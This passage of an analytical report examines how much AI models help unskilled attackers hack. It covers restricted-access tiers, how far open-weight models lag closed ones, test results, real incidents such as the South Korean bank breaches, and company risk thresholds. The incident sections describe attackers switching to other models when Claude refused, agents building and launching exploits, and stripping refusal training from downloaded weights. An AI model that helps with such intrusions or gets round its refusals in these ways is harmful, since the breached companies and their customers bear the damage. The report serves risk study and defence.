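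| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development | Organisations only | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical infrastructure and research on the most severe techniques | Organisations only, after a review that involves the US government | 25 |

Members of Project Glasswing move to the Specialized tier. All three tiers prohibit extortion and the mass destruction of data, among other things, and normally require Anthropic to keep records of use so it can look for misuse.

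To get access to a Mythos model, an individual needs a paid subscription, government photo identification and a description of their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Its published rules require a security qualification from some organisations that want Red Team Access, but not from individuals, so an untrained amateur who reports flaws to companies could plausibly qualify. The check on individuals mainly covers identity and purpose, so it probably deters criminals more than it excludes beginners. Passing it does not give an individual permission to develop exploits.

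Anthropic also limits what approved companies can sell. These companies can apply to use the model on a customer's behalf and hand over finished results, but they cannot yet offer a product that lets customers prompt it. Beginners therefore cannot buy a tool that specialists have built around the model, which would be one of the easiest ways to benefit from the specialists' work.

OpenAI has a similar barrier. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) reports that both companies require organisations to register before they can use the models that are best at exploiting flaws.

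### How soon downloadable models catch up

These rules do not apply to open-weight models from other developers, so how long they matter depends partly on how far those models lag behind.

In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses Epoch's Cyber ECI, an index that scores models' hacking ability on a single scale. The highest-scoring open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about the same as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

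The gap between releases depends on which date those months are counted back from. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe "today's best open-weight model" as level with the top closed models of six to seven months ago, which would mean March or April 2026. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, so on that reading it came out only four or five months after the closed models it matched. If Lee and Barry instead counted back from August, GLM-5.3 matched the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

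AISI's estimates are easier to interpret because they compare particular models. In July, AISI estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on its simulated networks. In a December update, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held.

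| Source and test | Open-weight model | Closed model or models it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, combined index | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | The best closed models at an earlier date | 6 to 7 months |
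| AISI, three newer simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights released November 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | About 5 months |

Open-weight models seem to lag further behind closed models in hacking than in general ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind the best closed models on a measure of general ability in early December.

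A few months can still be a large difference in ability, because the closed models improve so quickly. At AISI's February rate of a doubling every 4.7 months, a lag of six and a half months means that the best closed model can handle tasks about 2.6 times as long:

2^(6.5 / 4.7) ≈ 2.6

But if the lag stays the same, each new ability still reaches downloadable models about half a year later.

The biggest recent change is in building exploits, where open-weight models had been furthest behind. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench. GLM-5.2, released about two months earlier, had scored 21.4%, and Mythos Preview had scored 57.2%. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%.

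The CyberGym result does not show that GLM-5.3 is better than Mythos 5. The difference is under one point, Z.ai published its own model's score, and the two developers may have used different scaffolds. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) also reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities. That training could help the model more on a benchmark like CyberGym than on a real network. Even so, Anthropic, a competitor, agrees that the model is strong. In its *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues write that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete exploits on its own.

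### Forescout's two rounds of tests

Forescout's tests in 2025 and 2026 were much simpler but closer to a beginner's situation. Its researchers asked whether an opportunistic attacker who knew something about the subject could use AI to find and exploit flaws. They set two tasks on spotting a flaw in a short piece of code and two on building an exploit.

In 2025, Forescout tested 16 open-source models, and none gave a fully correct answer to any task. Across all the models it tried, including commercial ones and bots advertised to criminals, 55% failed the second vulnerability-spotting task and 93% failed the harder exploit task. The researchers had to steer the successful models through the exploits.

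In a 2026 test, all five open-weight models spotted both flaws. Two built the easier exploit, and Kimi K2.5 built both. Claude Opus 4.6 was the only closed model to build both exploits.

Comparing the two rounds exaggerates how much open-weight models improved in a year. Many of the models in the first round were small, while Forescout chose those in the second from the previous year's best performers and from models that did well on other benchmarks. Forescout also switched from chat assistants to agents.

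Forescout then gave the 2026 models the harder job of finding a serious, exploitable flaw in a real networking program. Opus 4.6 succeeded in three of five runs, while Gemini 3 Pro and the open-weight DeepSeek v3.2 each succeeded in one. The other four open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5, reported false alarms in all 20 of their runs.

Forescout describes Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 as accessible to inexperienced attackers because they worked without complex prompts. That description is fair for the short exercises, but it seems wrong for Kimi K2.5 on the real program, where a beginner would have received five false alarms and no real flaw. Forescout's researchers ran the tests themselves, so the results don't show whether a beginner would recognise a mistake. Newer open-weight models may do much better, but Forescout has not published a third round of tests.

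### Safeguards on open-weight models

Open-weight models can refuse requests too, but their safeguards are weaker in practice. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't monitor them, ban them or withdraw the model. AISI adds that people who have the weights can often undo the training that makes a model refuse.

Some of these models refuse very little to begin with. In an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

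Z.ai was more careful with GLM-5.3. It delayed releasing the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that it also added refusal training and systems to screen requests. But Fasano and colleagues found that these safeguards failed most of the time in simulated tests, while those on Claude models held. Anthropic benefits commercially from that comparison, but the results for GLM-5.2 support the same conclusion.

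Some downloadable models are too large for a beginner to run at home. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary laptop. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the general performance of frontier models within a year. A beginner can rent access to a larger model much sooner, though its host could add its own filters.

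Price is not much of a barrier either. AISI estimated that a long run on a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

### What a few months' delay is worth

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.3's weights in late August. If the two are about equally good at building exploits, restricting Mythos Preview kept that ability from the public for at most about five months.

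Fasano and colleagues argue that this gave defenders a head start. It certainly helped them find flaws, but by November maintainers had patched only about an eighth of those Anthropic had reported. Some of those reports were probably recent, but finding a flaw early gives defenders no lasting advantage if it stays unpatched for longer than the lag. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, expects the rise in newly disclosed vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off, which suggests that defenders need much more than half a year.

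A software fix protects users only once it reaches them. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, report that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six Firefox releases from fixes that were public but not yet in users' browsers. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000. Researchers rather than novices obtained them, but the result shows why a head start for defenders is more useful when software updates quickly.

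Critics of restricted access think it does little to stop attackers and leaves out most defenders. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that open-weight models had already caught up with restricted ones. Z.ai argues that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* points out that whoever draws up a list of a few hundred approved organisations can't predict who will be attacked next.

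Uren's argument was premature, because the best open-weight model in June, GLM-5.2, was significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, according to CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models. By September the argument was much stronger, at least for abilities at the level of Mythos Preview. The complaint about defenders is somewhat weaker now that Anthropic accepts individuals and smaller organisations, although approved users still can't use the model for everything.

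For non-experts, inconvenience may matter more than the lag. A refusal can stop someone who tries a familiar chatbot out of curiosity and then gives up, even if an unrestricted model is available elsewhere. Determined people are harder to stop. The inexperienced criminal who breached 14 companies used agents from two developers, and Forescout reports that criminal forums now favour commercial services and open-weight models over bots made for crime.

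Nobody seems to have measured how many beginners fall into each group. A trial could randomly assign novices to a closed model with its normal safeguards, the same model with the safeguards off, or the best open-weight model, all running in the same agent. Some novices should also be free to choose their own tools, so that researchers can measure how many look for another model after a refusal.

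## What do real attacks by unskilled people show?

In 2026, investigators described at least two cases in which an apparent amateur used AI agents to break into companies. These cases are good evidence that this can happen, but they don't show how often it happens or whether the attackers would have failed without AI.

### The attacks on South Korean financial firms

Between late September and early October 2026, an attacker stole customer data from several South Korean banks and lenders. The security company CrowdStrike found servers the attacker had used and published its findings on 7 October in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026).

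The attacker got in through supporting systems, not the core banking platforms. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) describes two of these systems, one that let loan brokers check the progress of applications and one that supported employees' mobile work. Shinhan Bank reported a breach affecting 25,000 people, and Yegaram Savings Bank reported one affecting 40,000. *当黑客也开始“有问题问AI”* (Huxiu, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the case, lists much smaller breaches affecting 119 people at KB Kookmin Bank and 89 at Hana Bank.

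*AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026) reports that by 22 October, regulators had confirmed incidents at 16 financial companies, which exposed the data of roughly 100,000 people. CrowdStrike could not confirm how many organisations the attacker it described had hit, so other people may have been responsible for some of these incidents.

The attacker's main tool was ARTEX, a free Chinese scaffold for penetration testing released in July 2026. It ran mostly on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the same model that Yu and colleagues gave to experienced testers. The attacker also used Claude Code and several other models. According to a Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *Experts Expect 'Security Reckoning' As AI Tools Find And Exploit Software Bugs* (2026), the attacker used the free Chinese models because Anthropic's tools generally refuse to take illegal actions.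 If so, refusals did little to hinder this attacker beyond requiring a switch to other models.

### Was the attacker really an amateur?

CrowdStrike could read the attacker's AI sessions because the attacker had left folders open on the servers. In one session, the attacker asked Claude where people sell stolen Korean data, which an experienced criminal would probably know. In another, they asked for a security researcher's CV that listed the results of the hacking, which an experienced criminal would not do.

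Adam Meyers, who oversees the CrowdStrike team that investigated, replied "All of it" when Moon asked what the AI had enabled the relatively unskilled attacker to do.

CrowdStrike was more cautious in its written findings. It had "moderate confidence" that the attacker spoke Chinese and probably wanted money. It thought the personal details in the CV request likely belonged to the attacker but could not confirm this. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* that some of those details contradicted each other. The authorities had not identified anyone when the report came out.

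The clues are also better evidence of carelessness than of an inability to hack. A competent programmer might have no idea where to sell stolen data. There is evidence that the attacker wasn't a complete beginner. CrowdStrike saw the same account name in earlier or separate activity, including vulnerability research and a suspected attack on a payment platform, according to The Straits Times' *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (2026). If that was the same person, they had at least practised. They may have been an amateur by the standards of professional criminals but still had some skill at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

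### How the attacker got in

The case seems to have involved software vulnerabilities, though easy ones. If the attacker had used only stolen passwords or a badly chosen setting, it would not be evidence about AI and software vulnerabilities.

*Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (2026), by the security engineer Julien Vehent, examines the two supporting systems using other people's reports of the attacks. Vehent concludes that both had a type of access-control flaw that testers have been reporting for twenty years, in which a program fails to check properly whether a user may see a record. Meyers also mentions attacks on a well-known type of database flaw.

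Vehent says the campaign used no zero-day exploits. Security professionals mostly use that term for flaws in products that many organisations run, whereas these services appear to have been the banks' own. Nobody seems to have published the flaws beforehand, so the attacker, or more likely the agent, probably had to find them. If so, the case is evidence that AI can help an apparent amateur find previously unknown flaws of a well-known type.

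This case is much weaker evidence about whether AI helps unskilled people build exploits. If a service returns records that it should have withheld, an attacker hardly needs an exploit. Meyers attributed the breaches to "no security and poor hygiene" on the affected systems, and suggested that banks which tested only their central systems had left the others exposed. The public accounts also explain how the break-in happened at only a few of the 16 companies.

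### An agent that turned patches into exploits

*GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a November report by Google's threat intelligence group, describes a more advanced operation. The group's analysts found an exposed server running a system of several AI agents. Whenever a patch came out for certain popular web applications, the system compared the old and new code, looked for the flaw, wrote an exploit and launched it. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google had never before seen attackers fully automate this process.

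The flaws were N-days, meaning they were already publicly known. Researchers had previously shown that GLM-5.3 could build Firefox exploits from public fixes, and these attackers did something similar against real websites. The stolen data pointed to French media, entertainment and education sites, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026).

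Google did not name a group or say how skilled its members were. The signs point in both directions. Somebody had to assemble the system, and the server also held scripts for keeping control of hacked websites and for removing rival attackers' tools, which suggests an established criminal. But leaving the server exposed was careless. A configuration file also contained instructions for the system's user, so the person who ran it may not have been the person who built it. (A coding assistant could have written those instructions too.)

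Google wrote that such systems have a "low barrier to entry", but this is a judgement about who could use them in future. The case itself provides little evidence about non-experts.

Another Google observation may be more relevant to beginners. After maintainers patched two flaws in PHP on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written many of them. AI had evidently made it easy to produce something that looked like an exploit, but anyone who downloaded one still had to work out whether it worked.

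Google also counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. Skilled attackers could account for the entire increase.

### Other cases involving low-skilled attackers

The best-documented amateur is the criminal who breached 14 companies. The research group OALABS published the case in June 2026 in *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*. The criminal was attacking others from a hijacked server. The server's owner copied the criminal's working folder before cleaning the machine, which gave OALABS a history of the criminal's prompts.

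The attacker wrote vague prompts full of mistakes and left nearly everything to Claude. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes how the agent looked for exploitable services, built exploits, ran them and copied the data. OALABS's account has a section on developing exploits for known flaws (N-days), so this attacker, unlike the one in South Korea, used such flaws at least some of the time.

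This is stronger evidence about AI use than the South Korean case, because the prompts show who did the work. But vague prompts can come from lazy experts as well as beginners. And if working exploits for those flaws were already public, an unskilled attacker might have managed some of the same break-ins without AI.

The attacker was much less successful at making money than at breaking in. *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* (Kashif, 2026) reports a failed attempt to steal $4 million in cryptocurrency. Claude and OpenAI's Codex raised most of their objections when the attacker tried to profit from the data, after the break-ins had succeeded.

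Some other cases of AI-assisted crime by unskilled people do not involve finding flaws. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a case of "no-code malware" in which a criminal sold AI-generated ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. Ransomware does its damage after an attacker has already got into a system. Expel's *Inside Lazarus* describes North Korean hackers who send software developers fake job offers and then a coding test containing malicious code. According to the newsletter *The Offline Turn*, Expel found that some people in this group could not otherwise write code. AI may have helped them a great deal, but they did not have to find a flaw, because their victims ran the malicious code themselves.

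In several other cases, the attackers' skill is unknown. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first attack in which Google believed AI had helped develop a zero-day exploit. Google thinks it may have stopped the attacker before the exploit was widely used. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes one criminal who planned, built and ran a mass theft of login details in under six hours. IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) reports that another hacker's agents breached more than 100 company websites. A large attack by one person used to suggest skill, but now the attacker may only need enough money to run agents.

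### Why incidents cannot measure uplift

Uplift is the difference between what a person achieves with AI and what they would have achieved without it, and an incident shows only the first. Nobody can rerun the South Korean attacks with the same person and no AI. People have found flaws like the ones used in these attacks by hand for two decades, so the attacker might have got into one or two of the banks anyway. I guess that without AI the attacker would have breached fewer banks and taken more weeks, but no investigator has evidence about that.

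Incidents also lack a denominator, because an amateur whose agent gets nowhere seldom makes the news.

Careless attackers are also easier to study, so the known cases give a distorted picture of which attackers use AI. Suppose that 1,000 attackers use AI agents and 200 of them are unskilled. If investigators recover the logs of 10% of the unskilled attackers and 1% of the skilled ones, they will have logs from 20 unskilled attackers and 8 skilled ones. Unskilled people would then make up 71% of the known cases but only 20% of the attackers. The two best-known amateurs both asked an AI for help with a CV and left logs where others could read them, which fits this pattern.

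An attacker's choice of tool does not show how skilled they are either. Vehent notes that a group aligned with the Chinese state also used ARTEX, in attacks that Microsoft reported on 21 October.

Most of the investigators sell security products. *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which announced Google's November findings, also promotes Google's AI defence product, and CrowdStrike sells security software. The South Korean banks and regulators confirmed the breaches themselves, but the claim that AI did "all of it" depends on CrowdStrike's interpretation of logs that outsiders have not seen in full.

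### What real attacks add to trials

Real incidents show how people behave when they want to carry out an attack. For example, the South Korean attacker used several models, which is a small piece of evidence that determined people look for alternatives after a refusal.

Attackers can also choose their targets, and this may be the biggest difference. Suppose that an amateur with an agent has a 1% chance of breaking into a randomly chosen company. If 40 such amateurs each attacked one company in a trial, there would be a 67% chance that nobody succeeded (0.99⁴⁰). But one amateur who tried 300 companies would have a 95% chance of getting into at least one:

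1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

This assumes that the attempts are independent and that nobody stops the attacker. It still shows how a trial could find almost no uplift on a typical target while amateurs with cheap agents broke into the weakest targets.

Real incidents also test real defences, which turn out to be uneven. A bank may protect its core systems well and barely test a service for loan brokers. Incidents also give some evidence about detection, which AISI's ranges could not. According to Vehent, no single request in the South Korean attacks looked unusual, and only the overall pattern revealed the intrusion. Google, however, found that current attack frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch. Both could be true, because an agent that uses a service normally produces less suspicious traffic than one that tries hundreds of exploits.

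Real attacks also continue after the break-in. The criminal in the OALABS case got data from 14 companies but failed to carry out the largest theft.

### Can anyone now be a "super-hacker"?

Meyers told the Washington Post in November that "anyone can be a super-hacker now", and that any "non-hacker" could use the free attack frameworks against different targets. The amateur cases support a more modest claim, that somebody with little apparent skill can now break into badly protected systems at several companies in a few weeks. Apart from the number of victims, neither amateur did anything that would impress a professional.

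The evidence fits fairly well with the view that AI helps skilled people more than unskilled people on difficult targets. Jay Kaplan, who runs the security company Synack, makes a stronger claim in *NSA official turned founder* (2026), that AI multiplies attackers' expertise. Taken literally, this means that people with no expertise gain nothing from AI, which the OALABS logs make hard to believe.

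Some of that evidence comes from Meyers's own company, CrowdStrike. CyberScoop's *Apereo hacks show how hard an experienced hacker can go* (2026) describes how one person breached a logistics company and two insurers between 4 and 9 October, probably through the same flaw in their login software. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker used a customised open-weight model. The AI agents worked in intense bursts, between which the attacker paused, adjusted the plan and fixed tools that had failed. Each attack went better than the last. In the third, the attacker worked out the company's own encryption method and took passwords and certificate keys in a 74-minute session.

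Meyers said this guided approach suggested "a more savvy user" and was more concerning, with much more potential impact. So Meyers, the best-known advocate of the "super-hacker" view, still thinks skill matters. Both positions can be true if AI has lowered the minimum skill for an easy attack while making experts faster at hard ones.

There is also disagreement about how much damage these attacks can do. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) cites experts who think established security controls can largely contain the threat. Meyers partly agrees, saying that AI is mostly "just doing what we already know" and that companies with good basic security can detect and stop these attacks. But the South Korean cases suggest that even large banks have systems that fall short of that standard.

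### What incident data would help

AI developers could supply part of the missing count of attempted attacks. They can see many of the attempts made using their services, including those that fail, and could publish how many apparent beginners tried to attack a real system and how far each got. Developers have no such records for open-weight models, so researchers could set up decoy companies with flaws of known difficulty and count every attack, successful or not.

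Incident reports should also state whether the attacker got in through a new flaw, a known one, a weak setting or a stolen password. For known flaws, they should say whether a working exploit was already public. Independent reviewers could rate the attacker's skill from the logs, looking especially at whether the attacker corrected the agent when it went wrong. The reviewers should not know how much damage the attack caused, since severe damage might make the attacker look more skilled.

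With enough records of this kind, researchers could estimate an effect without a randomised trial. They could first test which newly published flaws a certain agent can exploit, then compare low-skilled attacks on those flaws with attacks on flaws that defeat the agent. Suppose that attacks on the first group rise from 10 a month to 40 after the agent's release, while attacks on the second rise from 10 to 15. The estimated effect is

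(40 − 10) − (15 − 10) = 25 extra attacks a month

This works only if attacks on the two groups of flaws would otherwise have grown by the same amount. The flaws an agent can exploit are probably also the easiest for people to exploit, so researchers would need to compare flaws of similar difficulty for humans. They would also need to check that attacks on both groups had followed the same trend before the release.

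## How much uplift would be enough to matter?

OpenAI's thresholds for dangerous hacking ability describe what a model can automate, and Anthropic's main safety policy has no hacking threshold. Neither document gives a figure for how much help to non-experts would be too much. Such a figure would depend on how many people attack, how often they try, how much damage they do and how quickly defenders respond. A trial like RAND's is not enough to set that figure, because it measures only the change in people's chance of success.

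### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for cybersecurity. A model is "High" if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It can do that by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. A model is "Critical" if it meets either of two conditions:

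- It can build working zero-day exploits of every severity for many well-defended critical systems, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a high-level goal.

A High model needs strong safeguards before release, while a Critical one needs them during development too.

The cyber thresholds don't mention the user's skill. OpenAI's High threshold for biology does, since a model reaches it by giving meaningful help to "novice" users with a basic technical background. The Critical cyber threshold may still cover novices indirectly. If a model needs only a high-level goal, a novice can supply that almost as well as a professional hacker. A model that reaches only the High cyber threshold might still need an expert to set it up.

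OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. The model was apparently GPT-5.3-Codex, which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says triggered the designation in *After Mythos*. The group also repeats an allegation that OpenAI prioritized the model's release over its own risk controls.

On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra met the Critical threshold. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

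Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code from websites. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that test too, and used two zero-days that nobody had planted. In expert-led assessments, it also escaped a well-defended browser's sandbox and took full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account.

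That is strong evidence of ability, but OpenAI describes no test with beginners. The results on the newer flaws reflect the access OpenAI gives approved defenders, so an ordinary customer would get less help from the model.

A designation can also reflect caution. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. The framework's middle tier for cyber offence comes closer to a threshold based on uplift to users, as it covers models that give "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". But a small organisation could be five experienced programmers, so this is not a novice threshold either.

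These definitions may soon change. OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the *Preparedness Framework* (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026), but it still used the 2025 wording to judge Astra in September.

### Anthropic's policy and other yardsticks

The four capability thresholds in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) can't be used to check whether a model has become too good at hacking. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one concerns automated research. Anthropic covers cyber offence in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework with its own tiers, which it published to comply with California's law. Anthropic clearly takes hacking seriously, since it restricted Mythos Preview because of it.

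Anthropic has drafted a more relevant standard for the narrower purpose of rating how serious it is when someone bypasses a model's safeguards. SecurityBrief UK reports that a bypass counts as severe only if it gives people something beyond what is already widely available, or materially reduces the expertise, time or resources they need. Because it includes expertise, this standard is close to a definition of uplift for non-experts, but it sets no numerical threshold.

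Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework, and its researchers have separately proposed measuring cyber risk by the cost of an attack. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that every member company's framework names advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but that thresholds for them are hard to set and evaluate.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that METR does not endorse as ideal, sets a numerical threshold. A model reaches it if it can solve, half of the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. AISI later estimated 14 hours for the best models at 80% reliability, which is stricter than the template's 50%. Even allowing for the doubts about that estimate, current models have very probably passed the threshold.

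| Yardstick | Whose ability it describes | What it compares AI with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (cyber) | The model's | Existing obstacles to larger operations |
| OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | The model's, without human help | Nothing specific |
| OpenAI, High (biology) | Novices' | The tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, middle governance tier (cyber) | Small organisations' | Existing obstacles to larger operations |
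| Anthropic's draft on bypassed safeguards | Anyone who attempts a harmful task | What is widely available now |
| METR's template | The model's | The time and cost of human experts |

### A fixed or a moving baseline

The last column matters more than it may seem. Anthropic illustrates its draft with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A model that found the flaw before then would have helped attackers a great deal, but finding it now gives them no additional help because ordinary scanners can find it too.

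Comparing a model with what is available now makes sense for deciding whether to block that model, but it is a poor way to judge whether the world has become more dangerous, because small increases can accumulate. Suppose five successive models each multiply a novice's chance of success by 1.3. No single increase would look alarming, but together they would multiply the chance by about 3.7 (1.3⁵). A comparison with a fixed 2021 baseline would show the whole increase.

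Anthropic's policy partly deals with this, since the company promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risks from other developers' models.

### From individual uplift to total attacks

The simplest estimate of the total effect is

successful attacks = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success

Suppose that 1,000 attackers each make 2 attempts a year and succeed 1% of the time, which gives 20 successful attacks a year. If AI brings in another 1,000 attackers and raises the success rate to 3%, there are 120 successful attacks a year, six times as many, even though the success rate rose by only two percentage points.

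If better patching halves the success rate, the total falls to 60, which is still three times the original figure. To get back to 20, defenders would have to cut the success rate from 3% to 0.5%. If the patches arrive halfway through the year, that year's total is 90, because the attackers have six months at the higher rate.

By the same arithmetic, a small gain for many novices can outweigh a large gain for a few experts. The numbers here are invented.

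| Group | People | Attempts each | Success without AI | Success with AI | Extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10,000 | 2 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 100 |
| Experts | 50 | 10 | 20% | 30% | 50 |

The novices account for two thirds of the extra attacks, even though they gain only half a percentage point and the experts gain ten. A trial with 40 novices per group would have almost no chance of detecting a gain that small.

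But attacks differ in how much damage they do. If a novice's break-in costs the victim $50,000 and an expert's costs $2 million, 100 extra novice attacks cost $5 million and 50 extra expert attacks cost $100 million. With those numbers of attacks, the experts do more total damage if each of their attacks does over twice as much damage as a novice's. That seems likely, since experts can get into better-defended and more valuable targets.

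The novices' total could be too high for other reasons. Many of them would go after the same badly protected companies, so 100 extra break-ins might mean far fewer than 100 extra victims. If they all use the same agent, it may lead them to the same few flaws, and one update could stop most of their attacks. There may also be fewer than 10,000 novices attempting attacks, because many people who could attack a company with AI don't want to.

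Company thresholds mostly concern much larger harms than petty hacking. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company's governance framework uses a lower bar of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Losses from 20,000 break-ins at $50,000 each would total $1 billion, but they wouldn't come from a single incident. Petty hacking could therefore become far more common without meeting either definition. However, OpenAI also lists a greater volume of existing attacks among the dangers of a model rated High, so its concern isn't limited to single disasters.

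### A risk model with nine scenarios

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of calculation to nine types of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. For each type, they estimated the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success, then multiplied these to get the expected damage per year. They compared a world where attackers make little or no use of AI with one where attackers have unrestricted access to it.

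They broke each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do, such as getting into a network or running malicious code. They then multiplied the chances of success at each step to get the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

The researchers asked experts how each number would change if an AI model could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their level of confidence in that range. The researchers then drew many random samples from these ranges to get a spread of possible totals.

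The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part. These experts covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, because even that required 50 sets of estimates from each person. They discussed their disagreements at a workshop and then revised their numbers. To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 make estimates in the role of five different security experts, and one human expert checked its figures for implausible values.

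Expected damage was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine modeled scenarios. It was significantly higher still with a future AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. None of the four factors explained most of the increase, and neither low-skilled nor high-skilled attackers consistently benefited more from AI.

The exact sizes of these effects are too uncertain to rely on, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on them. On the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times those from the simulated experts. The simulated estimates of the chances of success were within 6% of the human ones on average, but those of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Multiplying three quantities that are each 70% too low gives a total about 37 times too low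 (1 / 0.3³).

The human experts also had trouble making estimates. One gave an estimate for attackers with AI that was a third of the figure for attackers without it, apparently because they overlooked the starting value. Another gave the same answer however capable the AI was. The experts also disagreed more about quantities as the hypothetical AI became more capable, which is when the estimates matter most.

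The ransomware scenario, whose estimates had the most human input, is also not about novices. Its attackers are in the middle of a five-level scale that begins with amateurs. The estimates are also based on outdated AI. At the time, the best model on Cybench, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 55% of the tasks, and the best agent on BountyBench completed 12.5%. The scenario in which AI solves everything is probably now a better guide than the one labelled "state of the art".

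Still, the exercise shows that better data would help most in estimating how many people would attack and how much damage they would do. The largest disagreements were about these two questions, and no test of a model can settle them. Trials and benchmarks measure the chance of success, which the human and simulated experts already agreed on fairly well.

### Help at the most expensive step

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the main danger is a sharp drop in the time, money or skill needed for steps that used to require a lot of them. Those requirements have kept many people from attempting sophisticated attacks.

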